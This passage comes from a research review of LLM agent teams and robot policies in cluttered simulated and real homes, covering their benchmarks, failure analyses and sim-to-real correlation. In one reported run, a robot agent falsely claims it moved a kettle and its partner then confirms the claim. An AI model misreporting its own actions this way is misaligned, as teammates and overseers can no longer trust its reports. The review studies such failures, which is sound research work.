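*MECoBench* also breaks down success by the number of target objects. These are the parallel results for Qwen3-VL 32B:

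| Targets | One agent | Two agents | Four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 76.5% | 100% | 94.1% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 93.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 43.8% | 68.8% | 81.2% |
| 6 | 38.9% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 7 | 38.5% | 61.5% | 75.0% |

Each row covers fewer than 20 tasks, so one task changes a figure by at least five points. Even so, success clearly falls as the number of targets grows, and it falls less for teams than for a lone agent.

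Each extra target in this table adds a delivery and another condition for success, while a dummy object adds neither, so the table does not test how agents handle clutter. An agent with two hands can deliver two objects in one trip but needs four trips for seven, with the same step limit. Success also requires delivering every target. If an agent delivers each target with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it completes a two-target task with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and a seven-target task with probability $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$.

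Clutter may still explain a small part of the decline. The researchers put up to two spare copies of each kind of target in the home to make targets easier to spot. Goals with more kinds of target therefore usually come with more spare copies, which nobody needs once the team has delivered enough. The table can't show how much of the decline comes from the spare copies and how much from the extra work.

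One experiment in the paper comes closer to adding distractors. It adds 30% false locations to the list that agents receive at the start, and it tests agents both alone and in pairs:

| Model | One agent, clean | One agent, false locations | Two agents, clean | Two agents, false locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 90.6% | 76.0% | 91.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 58.3% | 54.2% | 75.0% | 69.8% |
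| Qwen3.5 9B | 85.4% | 78.1% | 88.5% | 81.3% |

Adding a second agent reduced the loss from false locations only with GPT-5 mini, from 14.6 points to 9.4. It made little difference with the other two models. If partners mostly corrected each other's errors, pairs should have lost less than lone agents with all three. The true losses may be larger, because the paper gives a limit of 80 steps for the runs with false locations, but the clean scores may come from runs limited to 60. All three clean scores for a lone agent match those of the main runs, which had the lower limit.

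### Unneeded work on PARTNR

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) contains 100,000 household tasks for a simulated person and a robot, written in ordinary language and set in 60 houses. Some tasks let the agents choose how to divide and order the work. Others require a certain arrangement, such as two books side by side, or a certain order, such as removing the candles before bringing the plates. Some include actions that only the person can perform, such as washing dishes.

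The task-generation process also adds objects to create clutter, but seemingly not many, at least in the 1,000 validation tasks. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 5.4 objects per episode that an agent could act on, apart from furniture, and these must include the targets. An episode of Noisy-C-WAH can have 20 dummies, not counting its targets.

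Szlatincsán and colleagues wanted to know which information about a partner helps. Their agents send no messages. Instead, the researchers switch three features on or off:

- Observing: while both agents are in the same room, each can see what the other is doing, such as picking up an apple.
- Sharing: when the agents meet in a room, software merges what they know about objects, without recording who found what.
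- Predicting: before choosing its own action, an agent must name its partner's next one.

One of their measures is extraneous effort, the ratio of unnecessary rearrangements to total actions. It covers more than wrong grabs, because an agent can also waste effort on a target, for example by moving a plate that its partner has already put in the right place. These are the results without prediction:

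| Information | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.3% | 39.4% | 44.3% | 38.2% |
| Sharing | 69.6% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.8% |
| Observing | 58.5% | 36.5% | 33.0% | 28.1% |
| Both | 58.5% | 36.5% | 33.3% | 27.5% |

Observing the partner reduced wasted work for every model. Sharing information reduced wasted work for Gemini and DeepSeek and shortened their episodes by about a quarter, but it increased wasted work for both Llama models. It also lowered the 8B model's success rate from 60.9% to 54.3%. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that this model couldn't connect the new entries in its memory with its partner's activity. The shared information was always correct, so a weak planner can do worse when it receives more true facts about objects, even if no objects are added to the home.

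Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. Agents mentioned their partners far more often in their reasoning when they used prediction, but they may have acted on wrong guesses and left tasks undone because they expected their partners to do them.

The researchers also gave the Llama models complete knowledge of the home. About 94% of the extraneous effort remained for the 8B model and 86% for the 70B model, so most of it didn't come from missing information about objects. Szlatincsán and colleagues call it a coordination failure, but an agent that misjudges what the goal requires would also keep moving the wrong objects. Running the same tasks with a lone agent would help to separate these explanations, since unneeded work that persists without a partner can't be a coordination failure.

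Every configuration had only one run, which the paper names as a limitation. Its 1,000 tasks still make the averages much steadier than ten C-WAH episodes would. The standard error of a success rate $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{1000}},$$

or 1.2 to 1.6 points here, and about 2.2 points for the difference between two runs at the lower success rates. The 8B model's drop of 6.6 points with sharing is three times that. DeepSeek's gain of 1.3 points with observing, from 82.3% to 83.6%, could easily be chance. The researchers therefore rely mostly on effects that recur across configurations, such as the 15 drops out of 16.

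### Messages about things that neither agent has seen

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, added written messages to PARTNR. In one condition, an agent that sends a message gives up its turn to act. In another, it can write and act at the same time. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all of which are now old models. These are the main results for Sonnet:

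| Messages | Success rate | Both agents choose the same action | Dialogue turns per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Cost a turn | 52.9% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Free | 41.2% | 22.4% | 13.4 |

The agents conflicted much less when they could talk, but they completed fewer tasks. Success also fell by 36.8 points with Haiku and 5.0 points with Mistral Large when sending a message used up a turn. The conflict measure counts only identical choices, so two agents doing different useless things don't count as conflicting.

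The sample for this comparison is probably smaller than the 80 episodes the paper reports. A 70.6% success rate would mean about 56.5 successes out of 80, but each episode either succeeds or fails, so the count must be a whole number. All the published success rates for Sonnet would fit a sample of 51 episodes. With that sample, the drop from 70.6% to 52.9% would mean nine fewer successful episodes.

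To find out what went wrong, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür looked at each object, piece of furniture or room that a message mentioned by its simulator name, such as "toy_food_1". They then checked which agents had already observed it:

| Who had observed it | Messages cost a turn | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 110 (22%) | 95 (25%) |
| Only the sender | 59 (12%) | 31 (8%) |
| Only the receiver | 5 (1%) | 4 (1%) |
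| Neither agent | 337 (66%) | 245 (65%) |

About two thirds of the mentions were of things neither agent had observed. The agents had invented some of these things and were making plans for others they expected to find. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür argue that these mentions filled the receiver's picture of the home with unsupported entries and cancelled the benefit of the accurate mentions.

In one run, the robot falsely wrote in the first step that it had moved the kettle to the entryway. Its partner reported that it couldn't find the kettle, but then confirmed the claim. The two agents exchanged 34 messages and completed none of the task, whereas a silent team completed 83% of it.

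Mentioning something unobserved isn't always harmful, though. In another run, the robot told its partner where it had put a toy pineapple and how to place the toy food beside it. The classification puts half the mentions in that message under "neither agent". The team still finished the whole task, while a silent team completed a third of it.

The counts are also incomplete, because agents often write "the lamp" instead of a simulator name. In a sample of 60 messages, the automatic name search found 63 references to objects, while a language model searching for all references found 206. The share of references to objects that neither agent had observed rose from 67% to 82%, so the main finding still holds.

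This classification wouldn't identify a true but useless message. If Alice reports a real fork that Bob hasn't seen and the goal doesn't need, the mention still falls under "only the sender", which the paper treats as the informative category. Measuring irrelevance would require another label for whether the goal needs the object.

The finding that dialogue hurts seems to contradict *MECoBench*, where removing messages lowered success. Several differences between the two studies could explain this. *MECoBench* uses newer models and gives its agents a list of possible locations, so they have less reason to invent objects. Its sequential tasks also require handovers. The sharing feature of Szlatincsán and colleagues transfers only correct information, and it left the success rates of the three stronger models almost unchanged. This suggests that inaccurate content caused much of the harm on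 PARTNR, although the models in the two studies differ.

### Stale messages in AgentWorld

Messages can also waste time when they concern something that used to matter. *AgentWorld* gives teams of 3 to 20 agents long tasks in a role-playing game, such as mining ore, smelting it and forging a sword. The researchers inspected the messages that Gemini 3 Flash wrote during 100 tasks and sorted 61 communication failures into six types:

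| Type of failure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stale or redundant message | 23 | 37.7% |
| Wrong role or wrong agent | 10 | 16.4% |
| The other four types, including factual errors | 28 | 45.9% |

In a typical stale message, an agent asked a wizard whether he had the sticks for a staff he had already made. An agent can reject a dummy object by checking the goal, because the object was never relevant. The sticks were relevant earlier, so an agent needs up-to-date information about its partner to recognize that the question is stale.

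The 37.7% is a share of failures, not of all messages. Gemini 3 Flash sent an average of 11 messages per task, or about 1,100 in total. If each failure corresponds to one message, only about 2% of messages were stale or redundant. The classification doesn't show how many of these messages caused a task to fail.

Other results in the paper put a rough limit on what better communication could achieve. The success rate fell from 52.0% to 22.9% without messages, and rose from 52.0% to 60.0% when one agent could read every message and coordinate the team. Better communication might help with some failures, but many have other causes. Sending more messages isn't a solution either, since GPT-5 Mini sent four times as many as Gemini and succeeded in only 36.0% of tasks.

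*AgentWorld* also uses its logs to estimate how much of a team's work was useful. A language model works backwards from the action that completed the task and marks each earlier action that helped make it possible. In successful runs with Gemini, 61% of actions contributed. A human annotator agreed with the model on 69 of 84 judgements.

This method would not mark a pointless trip to a fork, so it could measure wasted work in a cluttered home. But failed tasks automatically score zero, so if two teams ran out of time, one that made a single bad grab would get the same score as one that spent the whole episode collecting forks.

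### Damaging or filtering the channel

Logs from ordinary runs can't establish how much stale information harms a team's performance, because teams struggling for other reasons may also write more stale messages. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by introducing delays, lost messages and stale data into the communication channel, so that researchers can compare runs with and without these faults. This comparison measures something different from AgentWorld's failure counts, because AgentWorld delivers messages intact and the agents themselves lose track of what has happened.

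*CommCP*, another system for cooperating agents, tries to prevent bad messages by filtering them by calibrated confidence. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, claims made with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time. Such a filter could stop an agent from reporting a bowl as the wine glass. It wouldn't necessarily stop a report about a fork, because the agent can be certain the fork is there even when it is irrelevant to the task, so agents in a cluttered home need to check messages for relevance as well as accuracy.

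### From a wrong grab to its cause

Logs from Noisy-C-WAH would help explain why REVECA's agents walked further when dummy objects were present. For example, if the agent Alice picked up a fork, the logs could show whether it already had the wrong relevance label or whether her partner Bob had just mentioned it.

The logs still wouldn't prove that the added objects caused a wrong grab. MECoBench's agents made wrong grabs without any added dummies, so some of the wrong grabs in a home with dummies would probably have happened anyway, perhaps with a different object. The researcher needs the same log from runs without dummies to know how many to expect.

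Correlations in logs can also be mistaken for causes. Longer episodes leave more time for both wrong grabs and messages, so the two will tend to occur together even if neither affects the other. In MECoBench, for example, corrections seemed harmful until the researchers compared episodes with similar numbers of mistakes.

If a log shows Alice picking up a fork, the researcher can restore the state just before she chose it and repeat that decision many times, with and without the fork. If she chooses an unneeded object much less often without the fork, the fork probably caused the mistake. If she chooses another dummy instead, such as a napkin, the researcher has to remove all the dummies to measure the effect of clutter.

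The repeats with the fork still in place are essential because a language model that samples its answers may have picked the fork by chance, and might rarely do so again even if nothing changed. Comparing the original mistake with new runs in a tidier home would then make it look as if tidying had prevented an error that was unlikely to recur anyway.

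## Clutter in tests of physical robots and in records of deployed ones

In Noisy-C-WAH, the simulator identifies the cupcake for the agent, and ready-made code carries out the grab. A physical robot has to find the cupcake in a camera image and reach it without knocking over nearby objects. Clutter can therefore make a physical robot fail in ways that the simulated test doesn't cover.

### A soup can taken for a bottle

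*PROGPROMPT* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test in which a language model planned for a robot arm. A vision model listed the objects on a table, and the language model used the list to write a short program of pick-and-place commands. The arm had four tasks: put a banana in a bowl, put a pear on a plate, put a banana on a plate and a pear in a bowl, and sort fruit onto a plate and bottles into a box.

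The results cover nine runs, four without distractors and five with one to four. Seven runs succeeded, and both failures were in the sorting task. The gripper failed in one run, which had no distractors, and the system mistook a soup can for a bottle in the other, which had two.

If the vision model listed the can as a bottle, oracle perception would have prevented the mistake, because the simulator would have supplied the right name. If the list was correct and the language model counted a soup can as a bottle, the same error could happen in C-WAH. Singh and colleagues blame "the model" without saying which one. They present the runs as a qualitative demonstration, and nine runs are too few to measure an effect of clutter.

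Some newer household simulations still don't test whether agents can recognize objects. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents the simulator's own segmentation of the objects in view, to focus the test on planning.

### A single measure of clutter

In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on vision-language-action models. These models turn a camera image and a written instruction directly into arm movements, without producing an object list that a relevance filter could shorten.

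The number of distractors is a crude measure of clutter, since eight objects close together can be harder to handle than eight far apart. Rasouli and colleagues instead calculate how much colour, contrast and orientation vary across an image at several scales. They combine the value from the robot's camera with one from an overhead view, because the overhead view includes objects that the robot's camera can't see.

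The measure uses only the images, so a scene gets the same score whichever object the robot has to fetch. This limits its use for studying distraction, because an orange is more likely to confuse a robot looking for an apple than one looking for a spoon.

For the simulated part, Rasouli and colleagues generated 6,000 scenes for six tasks, such as lifting a can of Coke or stacking cubes. They added 1 to 12 household objects to each scene as distractors, leaving out any that would have made the instruction ambiguous. They kept a gap around the target and discarded scenes in which distractors hid more than half of it. The robot therefore never had to clear anything away, although it might have to reach around an object.

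These are the success rates. The last column counts only attempts in which the robot touched no distractor:

| Policy | Original scenes | Cluttered scenes | Cluttered, no collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 71.1% | 47.0% | 9.3% |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% | 8.4% |
| OpenVLA (some tasks only) | 53.3% | 26.2% | 7.0% |
| Octo (some tasks only) | 17.3% | 11.7% | 1.1% |

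Rasouli and colleagues report that clutter lowered performance by as much as 34%. This matches the result for SpatialVLA, whose success rate fell by 34.7 percentage points when they added distractors to the original scenes. That is a 59% drop relative to its original success rate.

The three policies that ran on all the tasks touched a distractor in 68% to 87% of the cluttered scenes. The ordinary success rate doesn't count these collisions, so a robot that delivers a spoon but knocks over a glass on the way is still scored as successful. C-WAH's step count doesn't measure this kind of damage either.

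### Number, occlusion and agreement between policies

Success fell as the number of distractors rose to about five, then stayed roughly level. It also fell steeply until distractors hid about 20% of the target, then levelled off. SpatialVLA never succeeded at the highest level of occlusion.

These two effects are hard to separate, because a scene with more objects is more likely to have one in front of the target. Rasouli and colleagues also list success with and without occlusion, but for the three main policies the two figures add up to the overall rate. For π0, they are 12.4% and 34.6%, and the overall rate is 47.0%. The figures therefore look like shares of all scenes, and the lower one may partly reflect fewer scenes with a hidden target. A cleaner test would keep the same objects and move one in front of the target.

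The policies also differed in which scenes they could handle. At least one of the three main policies succeeded in about 67% of the cluttered scenes, while the best one alone managed 48%. Rasouli and colleagues take this as a sign of low agreement. But if the three had succeeded independently of each other, at least one would have succeeded in

$$1 - (1 - 0.24)(1 - 0.47)(1 - 0.48) \approx 79\%$$

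of the scenes. The actual figure is lower, so the policies succeeded in the same scenes more often than chance would produce. Part of the overlap probably comes from the tasks, since all three did best at lifting the can.

Another published figure conflicts with the 67% of scenes that the three policies covered together. Rasouli and colleagues write that CogACT shared only about 45% of its successes with π0, which would mean that those two policies alone covered about 73%.

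### Training a real arm with distractors

Rasouli and colleagues then tested π0 on a real robot arm in 216 scenes. They tested four skills in nine set-ups each, with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 distractors in every set-up. They had trained the policy on 42 demonstrations per skill, all without distractors. Success again fell as clutter increased, and the arm sometimes went for the wrong object with only one distractor on the table.

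To see whether better training data would help, they collected 45 more demonstrations per skill, this time with distractors, and trained the policy again:

| Measure | Trained without distractors | Distractor data added |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 47% | 65% |
| Success without a collision | 33% | 48% |
| Collisions | 38% | 27% |
| Failed grasps | 29% | 23% |

With 216 scenes per policy, the standard error of the difference is between four and five points for each measure. The 18-point gain in success is too large to be chance, but the six-point drop in failed grasps could be.

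The second policy probably also had about twice as many demonstrations, so the distractors may not explain the whole gain. Adding 45 demonstrations without distractors instead would show how much of the gain comes from having more demonstrations. The robot still failed in over a third of the scenes, even though the kinds of distractor were fixed. As with the software agents that Chen and colleagues trained under noise, the gain might be smaller with unfamiliar distractors.

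### Wrong objects in newer tests

Newer policies have the same weakness. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) crowded objects around a target in 1,000 simulated scenes and asked robots to pick up the target. They kept only scenes that a planner with full access to the simulator could solve. The three best policies, DreamZero, MolmoAct2 and π0.5, succeeded in 14% to 18% of these scenes.

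Every policy's success rate fell by more than half when the number of distractors near the target rose from none to five or more. In a sample of 200 scenes, reaching for the wrong object accounted for almost all of the decline. The three best policies all succeeded in the same 38 scenes, compared with about five expected if their successes were independent. This supports the view that some cluttered scenes are hard for many policies.

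Guru and colleagues suspect the training data, which for all the policies came from DROID, a collection of demonstrations on real robots. They had a language model count the objects near the target in 396 of these demonstrations. It found at most one object in 41% of them and five or more in only 9%. The policies therefore had little practice with heavy clutter, which is consistent with π0's improvement with distractor data.

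A robot is more likely to pick the wrong object when a distractor resembles the target. *ManipScope (2026)* includes scenes where the instruction singles out one of several objects, such as the second from the left or the one that isn't red. Across eleven scenes, 84.5% of the 9,587 failures involved a distractor, alone or with the target. *Veo-Act (2026)* adds look-alike distractors to trials on a real robot, after its developers noticed that policies often confuse similar objects.

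Testing several kinds of distractor would show how much this resemblance matters. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) compares three kinds in simulation: objects similar to the target, unrelated objects, and objects of the same category with different properties. A fork in a cupcake chore is an unrelated object.

### When the arm has to move things aside

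Some robot tests use clutter that makes the task itself harder. *RoboPRO (2026)* places obstacles at least five centimetres apart along the path the arm takes in a successful demonstration, so even a perfect robot has to go around them.

Kim, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *CLARO*, tested three systems that use a vision-language model to plan for a real arm. In the low-clutter scenes, up to seven objects stood well apart. In the high-clutter scenes, eight or more stood close together and could hide the target completely. Each success rate comes from 40 attempts, five in each of eight scenes:

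| System | Low clutter | High clutter |
|---|---|---|
| CLARO | 97.5% | 80.0% |
| ThinkGrasp | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| OWG | 67.5% | 22.5% |

The robot had at most five grasp attempts, so if it had to lift four objects out of the way, it had one left for the target. Part of the drop therefore comes from the extra work of clearing objects. CLARO can also push objects aside, sometimes several at once, which saves grasps.

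In Kim and colleagues' simulated scenes, removing the push tool lowered CLARO's success rate by 12.1 points in low clutter and 28.6 points in high clutter. Removing CLARO's memory of earlier actions lowered the rate by 18.3 and 35.7 points. REVECA's relevance labels also saved far more steps in cluttered homes than in clean ones.

Unlike the policies that Guru and colleagues tested, CLARO failed mostly when handling objects. On the real arm, 80.4% of its failures happened during grasping or pushing, and 19.6% came from picking out objects in the image. Relevance filters alone won't make a physical robot reliable in clutter, because a system that usually finds the right object can still drop it.

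The camera angle also matters. OWG scored one point higher than ThinkGrasp in the cluttered simulation, where the camera pointed straight down, but 27.5 points lower on the real arm, where the camera faced the scene from the front. Kim and colleagues explain that OWG plans its grasps for a view from above, and converting them to the new angle adds errors.

### Several physical robots in one scene

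*LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Borate, Rai B and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a dummy-object test with a physical team. One language model assigns work to three robots, and each robot uses its own model to decide whether something it notices matters for the task. When someone threw a red object in front of one robot, the robot detected it, judged it irrelevant and didn't report it. The other two robots finished their tasks without interruption.

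This filter acts earlier than REVECA's labels, which an agent uses to rank objects when it plans. Here, an irrelevant object never reaches the shared planner. That prevents useless reports that could mislead a partner, but a wrong judgement would also keep an important event from the team. One thrown object is a milder test than 20 dummies spread over a home.

*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) uses an even simpler filter. Two robots collected trash from several room areas in a laboratory, and one robot's vision model was set to detect only the kinds of trash on its list. It couldn't label an object as a fork, although it might still mistake a fork for trash. The robots also knew in advance where the trash was, so they didn't need to do most of the searching that clutter could disrupt.

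Other tests with physical teams examine different problems. In *Multi-Robot Task Planning for Multi-Object Retrieval Tasks with Distributed On-Site Knowledge*, Murata, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) had a language model decide which of two robots should look for each object. The model chose correctly in 47 of 50 cases, compared with 28 for random assignment. The researchers also ran the system on two real robots in a mock home, but evaluated those runs only qualitatively.

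*CoRE* (Zhou, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested two robot arms that worked together without exchanging messages, and they succeeded in 91.3% of attempts across five tasks. The researchers disturbed them by pausing or slowing one arm. This tests whether an arm can adapt to its partner's timing, which a dummy object doesn't change.

A physical version of Noisy-C-WAH would need two robots that search the same rooms, with and without added objects, and a lone robot for comparison.

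### Human help and robots in regular use

Researchers can count a task as a success even when a person had to help the robots. In another experiment by Borate and colleagues, an arm pushed a ball off a table so that it would fall into a box carried by three other robots. When the ball missed, no robot could pick it up, so the planner asked a person to put it in the box. The team completed the delivery in all five trials. An owner of these robots would have had to help five times, so a record of a deployed system should list requests for help separately from finished tasks.

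None of these studies reports a failure rate for home or warehouse robots in regular service. An operator who published one would also need to record how cluttered each scene was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a home robot succeeds in 95% of ordinary scenes and 60% of scenes with at least five objects around the target. If 9.3% of its scenes are that cluttered, as in the DROID sample, its overall success rate is

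$$0.907 \times 0.95 + 0.093 \times 0.60 \approx 92\%.$$

The average success rate is only three points below the rate for ordinary scenes, even though clutter lowers the robot's success rate by 35 points whenever it occurs. The average would rise if the owners tidied up before switching the robot on, because the robot would face fewer cluttered scenes, but it would be no better at handling them.

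## What a clutter test supports about a deployed system

Suppose a team of agents loses only a few steps when a researcher adds 20 dummy objects to its simulated homes. A buyer might conclude that a robot running the same software will cope in a cluttered home. Even if the small loss is not a fluke of ten episodes, the conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The robot recognizes objects correctly.
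2. The test clutter resembles real clutter in kind, number and place.
3. The robot runs the model that the researcher tested.
4. Everyone who moves things in the home shares the robot's goal.
5. Lost steps stand for the harms that matter to the people who live there.

If a premise is false, the robot may still cope, but the test result is a weaker reason to expect it.

### Recognizing the objects

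Chang and colleagues measured how much agents on PARTNR depend on help from the simulator. Two agents running Llama 3.1 70B completed 73% of the tasks when the simulator named the objects and supplied ready-made movement skills. The success rate fell to 57% with learned skills, and to 30% when the agents also had to build their description of the home from camera images. The average number of steps rose from 3,295 to 6,495 and then to 12,491.

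Typical recognition errors were labelling a shelf as a table or listing a living-room table under the bedroom, and the language model had trouble correcting them. Current vision software may make fewer such errors than the 2024 version. The amount of clutter also stayed the same in these runs, so they don't show whether extra objects make recognition worse. The robot-arm tests suggest they do, since a single distractor sometimes made an arm reach for the wrong object.

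Noisy-C-WAH can't test whether a system identifies objects correctly, because the simulator names every object. A small performance loss on it supports only the claim that the planner can handle irrelevant objects once something else has correctly identified them.

### Matching real clutter

Test clutter can be easier or harder than real clutter. Rasouli and colleagues kept a gap between their simulated distractors to prevent stacks and piles, which excludes scenes like a sink full of dishes. But their simulated scenes generally had higher clutter scores than their real ones, because the objects stood closer together and the backgrounds had more texture.

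Random placement also ignores how people arrange their homes. Forks tend to lie near plates, so a robot fetching plates will often find similar objects in the same drawer. If a researcher scatters the forks at random, the robot meets fewer of them when it is most likely to confuse them with something it needs.

To predict the loss in real homes, a researcher needs the loss for each kind of clutter and how often each kind occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unrelated objects cost a team 2 steps and objects resembling the targets cost it 15. If 40% of the chores in a home involve such look-alikes, the expected loss is

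$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 15 = 7.2$$

steps. A test that uses only unrelated objects would predict 2. The count of nearby objects in the DROID demonstrations is a start on the second part, but it describes training data for robots and not a sample of homes.

### Testing the right model

Seo and colleagues ran Noisy-C-WAH only with models from 2024 or earlier, and a robot on sale today would probably use a newer one. A new prompt or a longer memory could cancel any gain from the newer model. In the ablations, putting REVECA's whole memory into the prompt slowed the team down even though the model stayed the same. The developer therefore has to repeat the test after each change to the system.

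Even two models with similar simulated scores can perform differently in use. On PARTNR, Chang and colleagues compared the 70B model with an 8B model that they had fine-tuned on successful runs. With a simulated partner, the two models completed 73% and 70% of the tasks in 3,295 and 3,229 steps. The researchers then recruited 129 people, who worked alone, in pairs, or with a robot controlled by one of the models:

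| Team | Success rate | Steps | Share of sub-tasks done by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | No robot |
| Two people, one controlling the robot | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| Person and 70B model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| Person and fine-tuned 8B model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

The smaller model saved 825 steps with human partners but only 66 with a simulated one. Chang and colleagues attribute this to its speed, since it produced answers 8.6 times faster.

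### Partners with other goals

Seo and colleagues assume that all agents share one goal, have the same abilities and cooperate. REVECA's check for false plans relies on these assumptions, because Alice asks only Bob whether he has taken the cupcake. In a real home, a child may have eaten it, and neither agent would know. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the check may fail when the agents can't identify what made their information out of date.

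People in the home may also disagree with the robot about what counts as clutter. A robot that puts away a fork somebody has just laid out for lunch may finish tidying in very few steps but annoy the person it works for.

A human partner can also make a robot look better than it is. In the PARTNR results, people completed almost as many tasks with a robot as they did alone, partly because they adapted to its mistakes, but both robots tested slowed them down. If clutter made such a robot less useful, the success rate might hardly change, because the person would do more of the work.

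### What the step count leaves out

The number of steps taken is an imperfect measure even of basic competence. In the cluttered scenes of Rasouli and colleagues, CogACT and SpatialVLA both used about 37% of the steps they were allowed, but CogACT succeeded in twice as many scenes. C-WAH partly avoids this problem because a team that fails runs to the 250-step limit.

The metric also counts steps the same way for every object. Picking up a kitchen knife and leaving it within a toddler's reach takes two steps, the same as picking up a fork and putting it down. If a team left a knife there once in 200 episodes, its average would rise by 0.01 steps.

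Rasouli and colleagues also counted collisions, which comes closer to measuring harm. But they counted any contact as a collision, so nudging a sponge would count as much as breaking a glass. A home robot's developer would have to record which object the robot touched and what happened to it.

### Why the test is still worth running

A simulated clutter test takes few resources to run. *RoboWorld* (2026) is a simulator that uses a neural network to generate what the robot's camera would show. It repeated a real-robot benchmark for eight policies in 100 hours of computing time on one type of graphics processor. Noisy-C-WAH needs no image generation, and the language model uses most of its resources.

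A researcher can also repeat the test exactly, because the simulator can put every fork back in the same place for each new agent. This is hard to do in a real kitchen. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compares its simulated results with reality on only one task, because accurately recreating a scene's structure, textures and camera positions is difficult.

Most importantly, the test can reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in scores from uncluttered scenes, such as REVECA's poor performance in clutter without its relevance labels.

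A bad result is usually more informative than a good one. An agent that fetches unneeded forks even when the simulator names every object correctly will probably do no better with a camera. A good result shows only that the agent can ignore the forks in this easier version of the test. But a bad result can overstate the problem, because the test clutter may be denser than real clutter, and a person may correct mistakes that a simulated partner would not. The most defensible use of Noisy-C-WAH is therefore to find weak designs before anyone pays for trials with physical robots.

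### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

Some simulators rank robot policies much as real tests do. Researchers often measure the agreement with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.989 for the eight policies in *RoboWorld* and improved with the number of trials. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for four policies on three tasks.

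*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations between simulated and real scores on four tasks, even though the simulated scores were biased. Such a simulator can indicate which of two policies is better, but it can't establish how often a robot will succeed in real attempts. The starting scenes also came from the same kind of data the simulator was trained on, so the correlations may not hold for unfamiliar clutter.

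Agreement is weaker when researchers examine one kind of change at a time. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks, in three simulators and on a real arm. It changed the lighting or sharpness of the image, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object to be moved. These are the rank correlations, which are 1 if the simulator puts the policies in the same order as the real tests:

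| Simulator | Image | Layout | Wording | New object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.40 |

With only five policies, a random order would reach 0.70 or more about 12% of the time. The real scores are also uncertain, since each policy made only five real attempts per task and type of change. Still, values within one simulator range from 0.00 to 1.00, so an overall average can be misleading. SIMPLER, which has the lowest average, is the simulator Rasouli and colleagues used for their 6,000 scenes. They saw a similar decline with clutter on a real arm but tested only one policy there, so they couldn't check the ranking.

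*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant work on clutter. It compared nearly 800 pairs of simulated and real runs across five kinds of change and found strong correlations between them. In a larger, simulation-only test of 15 kinds of change, randomly added distractors had the third-largest effect, behind a new object and a new position for the target. This measure counts improvements as well as losses, so it shows how much distractors change performance but not how much they reduce it.

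A simulator can even rank policies perfectly in both clean and cluttered scenes and still be wrong about which one handles clutter best. In this invented example, the Pearson correlation is above 0.99 in both conditions:

| Policy | Simulated, clean | Simulated, cluttered | Real, clean | Real, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 85% | 65% |
| B | 70% | 55% | 62% | 47% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 40% | 30% |

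Policy A loses the least to clutter in the simulator (10 points) and the most in reality (20 points). The reverse is true for policy C. To validate a clutter test, researchers therefore have to compare the losses as well as the scores.

The result of a single run is harder to predict than an average over many runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that a real run and a simulated run from the same starting position may correlate poorly. It therefore compares each real run with the average of 20 simulated runs whose starting positions vary within a two-centimetre square.

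Research on computer vision has found similar differences between artificial and natural disturbances. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared how accurately models label the parts of a street scene in photographs with artificial effects and in photographs taken in real snow, fog, rain or darkness. The correlation across models was 0.759 when they averaged over all the artificial effects. It was 0.867 for snow, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes. A correlation of 0.270 accounts for about 7% of the variation between models.

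How closely artificial weather resembled real weather to the human eye was a poor guide to how well it predicted the real weather's effect. Artificial snow predicted the effect of real snow well although the images looked different, and artificial frost predicted the effect of real fog better (0.680) than artificial fog did. Dummy objects that look like real clutter may likewise be a poor substitute for it.

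All the robot studies here involve single robots handling objects, so they don't show how well a household simulation predicts the performance of two robots that search rooms and exchange messages.

### Random objects and chosen objects

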